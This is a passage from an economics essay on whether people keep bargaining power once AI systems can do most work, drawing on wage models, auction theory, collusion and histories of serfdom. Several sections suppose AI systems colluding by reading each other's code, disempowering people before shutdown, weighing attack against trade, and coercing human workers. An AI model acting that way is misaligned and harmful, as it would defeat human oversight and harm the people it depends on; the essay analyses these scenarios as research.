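The proof fails if production needs something else that is scarce, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with AI for it. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to help expand the supply of scarce inputs. Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident in their published response, *Discussion*. (This Thompson did not write the paper about AI systems and zinc.) They question Restrepo's assumption that doubling labor and compute doubles output, known as constant returns to scale. A shortage of rare-earth minerals, for example, could hold back growth however much compute there is.

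This is the most damaging criticism of the hopeful view because it affects the value of A. If compute has to be combined with a fixed supply of minerals, each new unit of compute adds less output than the last. For example, if output is the square root of compute times minerals, quadrupling compute halves A. The wage is A × α, so it also halves, and it keeps falling as compute grows.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. Workers now may be closer to the second row of the table than the first, in which case they would fall from 5 to 0.5. Past automation has tended to lower wages when it took over the most expert parts of a job.

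Restrepo also takes the growth of compute as given. Thompson and colleagues note that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. They cite an estimate that hiring people for computer vision work would stay cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year. If compute grows slowly, workers keep their scarcity premium for longer.

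Their last doubt is whether α is finite for every task. They find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, because human struggle is part of what fans pay for. If α is infinite for any task, the ceiling on the wage disappears, so it is important to know whether such a task exists.

### Physical work

Tasks that people find effortless, such as walking or handling objects, can take far more computation than logic or mathematics. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds the paradox to Restrepo's model of the economy. If even one physical bottleneck has an infinite α, people can keep a fixed share of output no matter how much compute there is, as in the second row of the table.

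In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of thinking, and compute grows by about 22 percent a year. AI takes over the thinking after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92 years. Between those two points, people receive half of all output.

Those dates depend heavily on the inputs, and the example has only half a million workers. If compute doubled every year instead, AI would take over the physical work after about 27 years. As Bara acknowledges, a very large α only delays automation. An infinite α would be hard to explain, since human bodies do the same work in real time and use little energy.

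### Checking what AI has done

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply to Restrepo that "humans will indeed be missed," because someone has to verify what AI produces. More compute makes it cheaper to automate work, but checking the results takes human time and experience, so AI systems will produce far more than people can check. Catalini and colleagues expect pay to shift toward those who can validate AI output and accept liability for it.

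Catalini and colleagues also describe how this advantage could erode. Experts who correct an AI's mistakes create the data that trains it to do without them. Automating junior jobs leaves fewer people to become experts, which could make existing experts scarcer and better paid for a time. They warn that an AI used to check another AI may share its blind spots.

Companies may also be unwilling to pay for checking even when it is needed. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to release unverified work because the companies keep the profits while others bear much of the risk. Unless the law makes those companies pay for the damage this work causes, human checkers could be badly needed and still earn little.

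Even companies that want every result checked may need fewer people to do it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models jobs as sequences of steps, in which AI can do several in a row before a human checks the result. In its example, checking a data scientist's report takes the same effort whether AI only drafted it or did the analysis as well. Because one check covers the whole chain, the chain's length is limited by how reliable each step is. If AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time, a chain of ten steps succeeds only 35 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 99 percent of the time, and one check can cover all ten. The demand for human checking then grows only if the amount of work grows faster than the length of the chains.

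Chaining also weakens the argument from comparative advantage. Giving one step to a human breaks the chain and adds another checkpoint, so a company may leave the step to AI even if a human would be the better choice for that step alone. If using the doctor saves $120 worth of compute, but handing the patient over and taking the results back costs $130, the company leaves the job to the AI. Demirer and colleagues found some evidence of this in records of AI use, where similar steps were more likely to go to AI when the steps next to them did too.

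In the interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel expected the problem to grow as companies design workflows around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people. Trammell agreed that including a human in such a workflow could lower the speed or quality of the whole product.

### Buyers who want a person

Some customers pay for a person's involvement as well as for the result. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls the part of the economy that serves this demand the relational sector, and includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality in it. For instance, AI might do most of a doctor's work while patients pay extra to hear the diagnosis from a person. Imas argues that as automation makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend a larger share of their income on such services.

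One piece of evidence is an experiment in which people bid real money for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a print made by a human, but only 21 percent to one made by AI. Imas also points out that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, with larger gaps for dining out, entertainment and education. Relational occupations employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, but that figure doesn't show how much of their pay is for being human, because until recently no machine could have done most of those jobs.

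Restrepo replies that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. Restrepo suspects that few people would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly and never got tired. α would then be large but finite.

Trammell has a different objection, which is that people have historically invented new things to buy as machines made existing goods cheap. A Mongolian in the distant past might have predicted that once horses, yurts and yogurt became cheap in this way, people would spend all their money on singers, but singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Imas accepts that labor's overall share may shrink but expects the relational sector to remain substantial. Which of them is right depends on how fast new machine-made products appear, and Imas says economists lack the data to tell.

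McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, suggest that buyers may value human work for a person's attention, the trace of a maker's effort, and having someone answerable for mistakes. Buyers will pay extra for these only if they can tell that a human was involved, so faked authenticity could destroy the premium. McGurk and Khachaturov propose certification but warn that the platforms running it could keep much of the gain. They also expect this kind of work to pay well but employ relatively few people.

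The demand for a human presence comes from people, as Patel pointed out, since it makes no difference to a machine whether a human makes the coffee. An AI system or its owner will pay extra for that presence only to win human customers. The premium therefore depends on those customers having money to spend.

### What rival owners add

Restrepo's wage formula assumes that employers compete for workers, which pushes pay up to the value each worker adds. Suppose the doctor from Smith's example would accept $50 an hour. If only one AI company were hiring, it could offer $50, even though each hour of the doctor's work saves it $120 worth of compute. Two competing companies would bid the wage up to $120. The $70 difference is the competition premium.

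Neither rival would pay the doctor $121, because using compute instead would be cheaper. If the value of compute fell from $600 to $300 per gigaflop, the rivals would bid only up to $60, and below $250 per gigaflop neither would hire the doctor. Competition ensures that workers receive the value of the compute they save, but it can't raise that value.

This works even if some companies are richer or more capable than others. If they can all rent chips in the same market, the rent sets the same opportunity cost for each of them.

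Competition can raise the price of human work further when compute can't copy that work. If patients would pay an extra $300 to hear a diagnosis from a human, and no AI can supply that, two companies competing for the only available doctor will bid up to $300, whatever compute costs.

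## The view that ownership, consent and rivalry itself keep a price

A doctor whose work no AI company wants may still own the land under the clinic. Rent from that land doesn't depend on what the doctor can do, so it could continue after wages have stopped. People might also be able to sell their permission or a promise not to help a rival, neither of which requires work.

### Living on what people own

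The economist Robin Hanson argued for relying on property in the 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*. Hanson compares a future with vastly more capable machines to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. Retirees have few skills to sell, and they care about low prices and safety from theft much more than about what the locals believe. Hanson thinks people should likewise worry less about giving machines the right values than about sharing a law with them that protects property. The machines' world would be so rich that a "retirement income" from what people own should buy a comfortable life.

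Hanson's condition is that the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people. An AI that ignored a human's title to land would then weaken the rule that protects its own. One reader objected in the comments that if people can build machines to obey the law, they can also give them other values. Another replied that markets have been fair only when something stopped the powerful from cheating, and that competition among many AI systems might do this.

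The value of this income depends on the price of what people own. AI can both lower wages and raise rents, because it adds to the supply of work but not of land. Suppose an economy has 100 units of land, and a person does as much work as one unit of compute. Output is the square root of the product of work and land. The wage is what one more unit of work would add to output, and the rent is what one more unit of land would add.

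| Units of work (human and AI) | Output | Wage | Rent per unit of land | Land that one wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.01 |

When AI multiplies the amount of work by 100, the wage falls to a tenth because each worker has less land, and the rent rises tenfold because each plot has more work done on it. The shortage of minerals that would lower wages in Restrepo's economy would likewise enrich the minerals' owners.

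Someone with a plot to rent out ends up with ten times the income, while someone who lives on a wage can afford a hundredth as much land as before. People need land for food and housing, so high rents hurt everyone who doesn't own land. In a computed example, Mohseni finds that a small elite that controls what AI depends on stays above its pre-AI baseline until AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. Well before that point, the rest of the population needs the AI to care a lot about people to stay above its own baseline.

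Power plants are a less dependable asset than land, because a high price for electricity makes it worthwhile to build more of them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article on giving AI systems some of the rights that companies have, Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest that a very powerful AI short of energy might develop fusion reactors and end the shortage. Owners of older plants would then lose most of what they had gained from the high price.

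Salib and Goldstein also point out that trade in resources alone ends once the resources have changed hands. A family that sells its land to an AI company gets one payment and has nothing left to offer. If it sold at the point shown in the first row of the table, it would also miss the tenfold rise in rent. Hanson's retirees therefore have to keep their property and rent it out, and they need tenants who continue to pay.

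### What a veto is worth

Consent can have a price even if the person who gives it produces nothing. Suppose a data center needs a power line across a county, and the county board must approve the line. The board supplies no land, power or labor, but the company can't build the line without its signature, and the project is worth 100 to the company. The company has three ways around the board:

| Way around the board | Cost to the company |
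|---|---|
| Move to another county | 30, including 12 for a year's delay |
| Generate power on the site, so that it needs no line | 40 |
| Lobby for a state law that overrides the board | 25 on average: 10 for the campaign, plus an even chance of failing and having to move for 30 |

The company will pay at most 25 for the signature, because the cheapest way around it costs 25. If noise and disruption from the line would do residents harm worth 5, the board will accept no less than 5. A lone company with all the bargaining power would pay 5, while two identical companies competing for the only line would pay 25. The payments that data-center companies make to host communities are partly a price of this kind.

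An AI that can do every human job still needs the signature as long as courts and police would stop construction without it. As with the grid connection, the price falls when doing without it gets cheaper. If generating power on the site cost less than 5, the board would get nothing.

A change in the law is a special threat because one statute can remove many vetoes. Suppose 100 boards could each charge 20, for a total of 2,000, but a lobbying campaign costing 500 would certainly override them all. Companies acting together would then pay the boards at most 500, or 5 each. Rivalry among the companies gives the boards some protection. If ten companies each deal with ten boards, a successful campaign saves each company only 200, so none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the others pay.

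The price also depends on whether the company needs one board's consent or several. If any of ten counties could host the line, their boards would undercut one another, like the competing groups in Mohseni's model, until the payment covered only the residents' costs. If the line has to cross all ten counties, any board can stop it, but the company still won't pay more than 25 in total. If each board held out for 3, the total would be 30, and the company would go around them and pay them nothing.

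### Paying to keep help from a rival

An AI system may also pay for human help to keep it from a rival. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no direct use for them but feared that other countries would get them, so Ukraine could earn money by not selling them to anyone. According to *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996), in 1994 the United States gave Ukraine $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million toward dismantling its nuclear weapons. Russia was thought to have canceled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

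Jehiel and colleagues turned this into a model of an auction in which the losers suffer a harm that depends on who wins. Economists call such a harm an externality. Suppose two identical AI systems bid for exclusive human help. The help is worth v to the winner and costs the loser e, perhaps because the loser's customers leave for the better product. At a price p, the winner is left with v − p and the loser with −e. Each system keeps raising its bid until it would do equally well by winning or losing, which happens at

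p = v + e.

With v = 10 and e = 30, the winner pays 40 for something worth 10 and ends up no better off than the loser. A single buyer would have paid only the reservation price. If that is 5, the competition premium is 35, most of it from the wish to deny help to the rival. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, prove the general result for two bidders, that the winner pays at least the loser's value plus the harm the loser suffers. Jehiel and colleagues suggest that star employees are expensive partly because their pay reflects the profit an employer would lose if a competitor hired them.

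A cheap substitute limits this price too. If both systems could get the same help from a machine for 12, neither would bid more than 12 for the human, because a higher bid would not stop the rival from buying that help from a machine.

People might earn even more by helping neither system. They could tell each system that its rival will get their help unless it pays. Each would pay up to 30 to prevent that, for a total of 60, compared with 40 from the auction. With three systems that could each harm the other two by 30, the total would be 90. Jehiel and colleagues show that a seller does best by selling to no one if every possible buyer would harm the others more than it would gain for itself.

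The threat works only if the buyers believe it and cannot pay one another to refuse together. The seller must also control the whole supply. One government held Ukraine's missiles, but millions of people can offer help to an AI system, and a promise of neutrality is worth little if some of them sell help privately.

The price is less certain when there are more than two bidders. Suppose that human help is worth 10 to each of three AI systems. Each of the two leaders would lose 30 if the other got the help, but only 5 if the third system did. The third would lose 20 if either leader won. Under Jehiel and Moldovanu's analysis, the leaders could bid against each other up to about 40, or both hold back and let the third system win at about 15, and either outcome is stable once the bidders expect it.

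A bidder may do better by staying out, since its presence can frighten others into bidding more. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe the takeover battle for the mineral water company Perrier, in which the French food group BSN proposed that its powerful Swiss rival Nestlé take control. BSN's head was reportedly more afraid of the other bidder, Italy's Agnelli group.

### When help adds nothing

The harm e comes from what human help does for the winner. Other countries feared Ukraine's missiles because the missiles could be used. But if AI systems can do everything just as well without people, a rival gains nothing from human help, so keeping it from the rival is worth nothing.

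Adding this harm to Mohseni's model raises the most an AI will give up, but only while it still needs people. If an AI that loses the bidding also loses a fraction e of its full output because its rival has human help, it will bid up to 1 − θ + e instead of 1 − θ, where θ is its independence. When θ is 0.4 and e is 0.2, the limit rises from 0.6 to 0.8. When θ reaches 1, human help no longer makes the rival stronger, so e and the bid are both zero.

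A very close contest is an exception, because a tiny addition can decide it. Suppose two AI systems compete for a contract worth 1,000, and the one with the higher score gets all of it. Both score one million points, so each has an even chance of winning, and human help would add one point. Buying the help raises a system's expected winnings from 500 to 1,000, while letting its rival buy it lowers them to zero. Each system will therefore bid up to 1,000 for a single point. If one of them is already two points ahead, the help changes nothing and neither will pay for it.

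The exception is weaker when luck affects the outcome. If each point of lead adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to the chance of winning, the bidder who gets human help gains 0.1 and the other loses 0.1, so the bids stop at 0.2. A tiny contribution gets a high price only when the contest is nearly even and nearly free of luck.

### Small partners in a coalition

Majority votes can meet both conditions. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest in their 2023 draft *The Polarity Problem* that people could keep some influence in a world of several superintelligent AI systems, even if most did not share human values. Small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and people might do the same.

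The draft doesn't estimate how much influence that would be, but a simple voting example gives an idea. Suppose one AI controls 48 percent of the votes, another controls 47 percent and people control 5 percent. Any two of the three have a majority, so people are as useful a partner to either AI as the other AI is, even though it has about nine times their votes. If the larger AI grows to 52 percent, it can win alone and has no reason to offer people anything for their votes.

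In this example, people hold the deciding votes only if their share is larger than the gap between the two AIs. If people have 5 percent of the votes, the AIs must be less than 5 percentage points apart, and if people have 0.05 percent, the gap must be less than 0.05 points. If people's share of power shrinks as AI systems grow, the rivals must be more and more evenly matched for people's cooperation to keep its value.

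The price would also be unstable. If one AI promised people half the gains from ruling together, the other could offer them more, or offer its rival a deal that excluded people. Jehiel and Moldovanu find a similar problem when a deal harms those outside it. In all the interesting cases of their model, some group of the parties can do better by breaking whatever agreement they reach, even if the parties can pay one another.

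Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several powerful AIs would be safer for people than one, but they warn that people could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between the AIs. They are also not sure that several would survive. In their simplest model, the first AI ends up alone if it can prepare an attack before the second has caught up and prepared a defense. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defense takes 3, the second AI survives only if it is less than 27 days behind.

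### Contract and property rights for AI systems

People can earn money from rents, permits and promises of neutrality only if the buyer has to pay as agreed. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes such agreements between people and AI systems nearly impossible, partly because it lets an AI's owner take whatever the AI earns, forbid it to trade, or delete it. They expect an AI with goals of its own to try to disempower people before people can shut it down.

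They propose giving AI systems three rights that companies already have:

- the right to make contracts, so that each side can sue if the other doesn't deliver or pay;
- the right to own property, so that an AI can keep what it earns;
- the right to sue for damages, so that people can't get better terms by threatening to destroy the AI.

A single contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Ordinary deals, such as computing time in return for a vaccine, are small enough for courts to handle. In Salib and Goldstein's numerical example, an AI that attacks while people are still trading with it gets 5,000 and ends the game. Each round of peaceful trade gives each side 3, so after 1,667 rounds the AI has earned more from trade than it would have from attacking.

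That calculation assumes that the AI is perfectly patient. Salib and Goldstein write that, in general, impatience would mean that more rounds were needed, but it can also make trade worth less than an attack however many rounds there are. If the AI values each round at 99.9 percent of the one before, endless trade is worth only 3,000 to it. With these payoffs, the figure must be above 99.94 percent for trade to be worth more than an attack. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show how much the argument depends on trade with people being valuable.

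Salib and Goldstein treat AI systems as one party, so their case does not consider rivalry among them. *Against Coercion*, a proposal from November 2026, does. It would give AI systems legal personhood and ownership of their own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and of the computing power they need to exist. It argues that AI systems would value these rights because the rights would protect them from one another as well as from people. For now, only human institutions can grant such rights, so AI systems might give something in return for them even if they no longer needed human work.

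In Salib and Goldstein's example of a deal, people own all the computers and can sell time on them. Under this offer, AI systems would own the computing power they need to exist, and nobody could take it away. People would therefore give up one of the most valuable things they have to sell.

### The limit for the most capable systems

Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for AI systems of moderate power, which are too strong for people to control reliably but would still run a risk by fighting them. They accept that rights would make no difference to a system that could defeat people with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trading with them. They also warn that an AI might use its rights to buy the means to become that powerful. To prevent this, they suggest making the rights conditional on duties, which could include a ban on improving at tasks that people still do better.

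Their example of a war over resources shows how much protection the threat of conflict gives. If each side has an even chance of winning and the fighting would destroy 20 percent of everything, each can expect 40 percent from a war. Both sides therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 percent.

People's protection shrinks as the AI gets stronger. If the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 2 percent of the total, it could expect 93.1 percent from fighting, and people could expect 4.9 percent. Leaving aside the gains from later trade, the AI would prefer war to any peace that left people with more than 6.9 percent, so people who legally owned half of the land could not count on keeping it.

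### Who would enforce the law

Mohseni accepts that laws could protect people after they had lost their leverage, provided the laws still bound the AI, but somebody would have to enforce them. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If it is a constraint built into the original AI, then people have aligned that AI after all. Mohseni concludes that relying on law still leaves open the question of whether the enforcer is aligned.

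This leaves out the possibility Hanson's argument relies on, that several AI systems would enforce property law because each fears what the others would do without it, even if none of them cares about people. An AI might also worry about the precedent of taking people's property, since newer systems will eventually overtake it and could then take its property too. This works only if no single AI is strong enough to ignore the rest and the systems can't agree on a law that protects them but leaves people out.

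They could find that exclusion costly and still choose it. Salib and Goldstein cite a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism and took all their assets. Lenders could not recover money from imprisoned merchants, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The confiscations hurt the whole country's trade, but the king and the nobility could do little to stop them.

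## The view that competition fails to raise the price even while humans are needed

AI systems might depend on human work and compete with one another in everything else, yet still pay people almost nothing. This could happen because people undercut each other, because the systems avoid bidding for human work, or because the systems take what they need. Portugal's merchants were in a similar position when they lost their property while the country still needed their trade.

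### More people than jobs

Mohseni proved that if identical groups of people can each supply what an AI needs, they will undercut one another until the winner gets only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal. If the winner got more, another group could replace it by asking for slightly less. This holds however much the AI depends on the input.

That proof has only one buyer, and a second buyer helps people only if there is enough work. Suppose each job is worth 100 to an AI system, anyone can do it, and every worker's reservation price is 20. Two rival systems would then pay these wages:

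| Jobs at each system | Total jobs | Workers | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Anything from 20 to 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 100 |

With two jobs and two workers, any wage in the range is stable, including 60. Neither system has a reason to offer more, because it already has the one worker it needs, and neither worker has a vacancy to move to. Adding a third worker lowers the wage to 20, even though the systems still compete and still need people.

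Game theorists call this pattern the glove game. Some players own a left glove, others own a right glove, and only a pair is worth anything. The core is the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by dealing only with one another. With two jobs and three workers, the core contains only one division. One worker has no job and can't gain anything, because the other four players can fill both jobs without them. Either system could hire that worker for slightly more than 20, so neither will pay anyone else more than that.

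The result would be the same with a million jobs and a million and one workers. Adding two jobs would raise everyone's wage from 20 to 100. So the number of jobs matters more than the number of AI systems. If the rest of the economy grew quickly while AI still couldn't do some essential task, as in the early stages of Restrepo's model, jobs in that task might well outnumber the people able to do them.

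Actual wages would swing less, because people differ in what they will accept. If the three workers had reservation prices of 20, 35 and 60, the two jobs would go to the first two at a wage between 35 and 60, because the second worker won't take less than 35 and the third would compete for a job at any wage above 60. The reservation price of the first person left out therefore caps the wage. Savings or a public income that let that person refuse bad offers would raise the cap for everyone who has a job.

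The Shapley value, another solution from cooperative game theory, leaves the crowded side better off. It gives each player the average of what they add to the group over all the orders in which its members could join. With two jobs and three identical workers, each worker would gain about 19 and each AI system 52. An arbitrator might choose that division, but in an open market the worker without a job could undercut it by offering to work for less.

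### Selling together

One reply is that workers can form a union. Suppose all three agree not to work for less than 60. Both systems still hire, since each job is worth 100 to them, and the two employed workers earn 80 more in total than their reservation prices. If they split this equally with the third worker, each gains about 27.

The third worker could gain 39 by breaking the agreement and working for 59, until the worker who had lost a job offered to work for 58. A union therefore has to punish members who undercut it and keep outsiders from replacing its members. Strikes, licensing rules and laws that protect collective bargaining help with this.

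A union of everyone whose work sustains AI would have tens of millions of members, by Cotra's guess, and billions of other people could learn some of their jobs. But few outsiders could replace an experienced chip engineer at short notice, so small groups with rare skills or exclusive control of some equipment have the best chance of holding out.

Their success wouldn't necessarily help anyone else. In Mohseni's example of an elite that controls what AI depends on, the rest of the population falls below its pre-AI baseline long before the elite does, but only because Mohseni gives the population less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. If both values were the same as the elite's, the population would also be above its baseline when AI was 50 percent independent. Organizing could give ordinary people some of that bargaining power.

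### Buyers that hold back

Even when jobs outnumber workers, the AI systems may be able to avoid a bidding war. In the last row of the table, each system pays 100 for work worth 100 and gains nothing. If one system gives up a vacancy, there are three jobs for three workers, and the wage could fall as low as 20. That system would then gain 80 from its single worker without communicating with its rival.

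An explicit agreement would work in more cases. Two systems that want the same worker could toss a coin and let the winner hire at 20, so each expects to gain 40. Human employers have made similar agreements not to poach one another's staff.

The loser of the toss has a strong reason to cheat, because it would gain 79 by offering 21. Suppose the systems face the same choice in every period, and one act of cheating ends the agreement for good. With N bidders and a fair draw each time, a loser keeps to the agreement only if it values each period at least about N/(N + 1) as much as the one before. That minimum is 67 percent for two bidders, 91 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred. A third bidder therefore makes collusion harder to sustain, even though it doesn't raise the price when two are already competing rather than colluding.

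AI systems might be able to cooperate even in a game that they play only once. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that do this by reading each other's source code. For example, each system could run a program that offers 20 if its rival's program is identical and otherwise bids up to 100. Neither would gain by switching to a different program, because its rival would then bid the price up to 100.

Copies of one model would pass that test automatically. If a hundred companies used copies of the same three models to hire people, there might be only three independent bidders. Systems that could merge into one would not need an agreement.

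Copies of a model don't necessarily have the same interests. Two copies of a chess program play to beat each other, and two copies of a model that work for rival companies could compete just as hard for human cooperation. They would act as one buyer if both cared about the same outcome, and as rivals if each cared only about its own company's profit. Which is more likely depends on how developers train them.

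Reading a rival's code may also reveal little. Hadfield and Koh stress that the goals of today's models are opaque, even though people built them. Two copies of the same model can confirm that they match, but a model can't easily inspect the billions of numbers in a different model and work out what it will bid. Leading companies keep those numbers secret from their competitors.

Evidence from simpler algorithms supports both sides. Hadfield and Koh cite signs of collusion after German gas stations adopted algorithmic pricing in 2017. They also describe simulated financial traders that learned to trade less aggressively after random losses. In some simulations, though, forcing the algorithms to try more alternatives pushed prices back toward the competitive level. This suggests some of these algorithms colluded because they had never discovered that competing would be profitable. More capable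 systems would probably discover this, but they would also be better at colluding on purpose.

Collusion is least likely when human help would give one system a lasting lead. The system that lost the coin toss would then have no later rounds in which to benefit, so the threat of ending the agreement would not keep it from breaking the agreement.

Even a perfect cartel of buyers has to pay each worker at least 20. If the workers also had a perfect union, the two sides would bargain over a price between 20 and 100, and the result would depend on their skill and patience.

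### Taking instead of paying

That minimum of 20 exists only if people can refuse. Suppose an AI system could force someone to do a job worth 100 by spending 30 on guards and 10 on food and shelter. A lone buyer that can hire willing workers at 20 has no reason to do this, but a system that would have to pay 100 because of a rival would save 60 by using force. Competition can therefore make force profitable by raising the price of voluntary work.

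The economist Domar (1969) used a similar idea in *The Causes of Slavery* to explain Russian serfdom. From the late fifteenth century, Russia fought long wars and paid its soldiers in land. The land was worth little without peasants to farm it, and peasants were scarce, especially after many left for newly conquered territory. Landowners competed fiercely for those who remained. Russian peasants were free to move before 1550 but were serfs a century later.

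Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can't all exist together. If peasants can start their own farms or move to another estate, competition raises their pay to nearly everything they produce, leaving landowners almost no income. Landowners can live off the peasants' labor only if the government takes away the peasants' right to leave. Landowners then stop competing for workers, and each can keep whatever the peasants produce beyond what they need to survive.

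On this account, coercion becomes pointless when workers are so plentiful that free people earn barely enough to live on. Domar concluded that serfs in a crowded country would eventually gain their freedom but stay poor. By the same reasoning, an AI system would have the strongest motive to enslave people while their labor was scarce and valuable, and little once machines could do the work cheaply.

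Domar recognized that a scarcity of workers alone doesn't produce serfdom. The northern United States had plenty of land and few workers, but its farmers were mostly free families. Government policy was decisive, and Domar's model doesn't explain why governments choose as they do.

### How alternatives reduce force

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, worked out when an employer gains from using more force. In their model, an employer spends money on force and offers a worker a contract that pays for success and may punish failure. The worker can accept the contract or run away. Running away is worth

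outside option − force,

where the outside option is what the worker can get elsewhere. The employer only has to offer a contract that is as good as running away, so each extra unit of force reduces the necessary payment for success by one unit.

The employer saves that unit only when the work succeeds. A unit of force saves 0.8 on average if the worker tries hard and succeeds 80 percent of the time, but only 0.4 if the worker succeeds 40 percent of the time. Employers who want more effort therefore buy more force.

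When workers have a better outside option, their effort costs the employer more, so the employer settles for less of it and uses less force. Workers benefit from both the better alternative and the weaker threat. A higher price for the product has the opposite effect. Workers are also worse off with more productive employers, who use more force because they gain more from effort. If that applied to AI systems, humans might be worst off working for the most capable one.

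Scarcity of workers makes their product more valuable, which encourages coercion, but it also improves their alternatives, which discourages it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion increases if the value of the product rises by more than the value of the alternatives.

Proponents of this view assume that coercive employers don't compete to attract workers, so a rival employer matters only as a place to escape to. Suppose free work is worth 50 and every coercive employer uses 20 units of force. If a runaway has a 50 percent chance of ending up with another coercive employer, escape is worth 30, before subtracting the force used by the employer they are leaving. If the chance is 80 percent, escape is worth −30, because the worker will probably have to run away repeatedly, losing 20 each time. A hundred rival AI systems would therefore offer people no protection if all of them used force,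 but a single system that paid fairly might protect many people if they could reach it.

Force is also less useful for getting skilled work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that coercion is rare in skilled jobs partly because coerced workers avoid learning skills that would make them more valuable to their employer, and may even gain from sabotage. An AI that needed a chip engineer's judgment would have more reason to pay than one that needed ditches dug. Land and power plants are easier to seize, but people still have to run them until machines can.

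### Western and eastern Europe after the Black Death

The Black Death made labor scarce across much of Europe from the late 1340s. Rogowski (2023), in *Exogenous Loss of Labor*, estimates that the population had fallen by about two thirds by 1420. In most of western Europe, wages rose, rents fell and serfdom eventually ended. But Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) found in a review of the research that wages did not stay high everywhere. In much of the land east of the river Elbe, lords later imposed heavier labor duties and tied peasants to their estates.

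Some historians attributed the end of western serfdom to better opportunities for survivors of the Black Death, especially in cities. Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that population had also fallen in the east, where coercion increased. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer a way to reconcile these outcomes. Western peasants could leave for cities, so labor scarcity improved their alternatives. Eastern cities were fewer and weaker, while western demand for eastern grain made each peasant's work more valuable to the lord, which increased the incentive to coerce.

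Historians disagree about whether the comparison is fair. Broadstreet's *How the Black Death Changed European History* points out that the plague often caused only minor outbreaks in the east. If so, the two regions did not suffer the same shortage. Conditions also varied within the east, and some historians doubt that most villagers there were serfs in the full sense.

Others put more weight on politics. Peters (2023), in *Government finance and imposition of serfdom after the Black Death*, argues that rulers had no interest in serfdom and imposed it only where they depended on the nobility for money. Bosshart and Dittmar (2022) emphasize the struggle between lords and cities over the income that the plague had shifted to the cities. Self-governing cities declined in the German-speaking lands east of the Elbe, where lords were already powerful, and that decline predicts where coercion later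 took hold.

Later plagues in Estonia provide a cleaner test. In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) collected thousands of contracts listing how many days serfs had to work for their lords. Plague deaths varied widely even between neighboring manors, and Raster found that soil, crops and distance from roads did not explain the local differences. After each of three plagues between 1601 and 1712, lords whose manors had lost more people demanded more labor for the same amount of land. The last of these plagues killed an estimated 57 percent of the population.

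The increase was larger where serfs had fewer alternatives and lords had more monopsony power. Raster notes that serfs had fewer options when one noble family owned several adjacent manors. The lords also controlled access to the cities and helped one another recover runaways, so they acted together as buyers of labor as well as using force.

*Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2017), a study of more than 11,000 Bohemian villages in 1757, likewise found heavier coercion where labor was scarcer. But both studies cover places where lords already had the legal power to coerce. They are good evidence that scarcity makes existing serfdom harsher, but much weaker evidence that it turns free people into serfs. The comparison with AI would be most worrying if AI systems, or their owners, already controlled the courts and police.

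### When rivals defend the right to leave

Bidding among AI systems raises the price of human cooperation only if people are scarcer than the jobs or can bargain as a group. The AI systems must also make their decisions separately, and people must be free to refuse one system and go to another. More rivals can help by creating more jobs and by making a buyers' cartel harder to maintain. But having more rivals doesn't stop people from undercutting one another, and it can increase the temptation to use force.

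Rivalry among buyers of labor can also protect workers' freedom to leave, because some buyers benefit from that freedom. In Domar's account, Russia's magnates attracted peasants with privileges and protection, so they wanted peasants to be able to move. Soldiers who had received land kept losing workers to the magnates and pressed the government to stop the peasants' movement. The peasants lost their allies when Ivan the Terrible and then a civil war weakened the magnates.

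Domar admitted that the hypothesis did little to explain England after the Black Death, but suggested that landowners there were too divided to bring serfdom back. Those who had lost the most workers wanted peasants to be free to move, and those who had lost the fewest didn't. Similarly, an AI system that could outbid its rivals would have a reason to defend people's right to change employers, while one that was repeatedly outbid would have a reason to restrict it.

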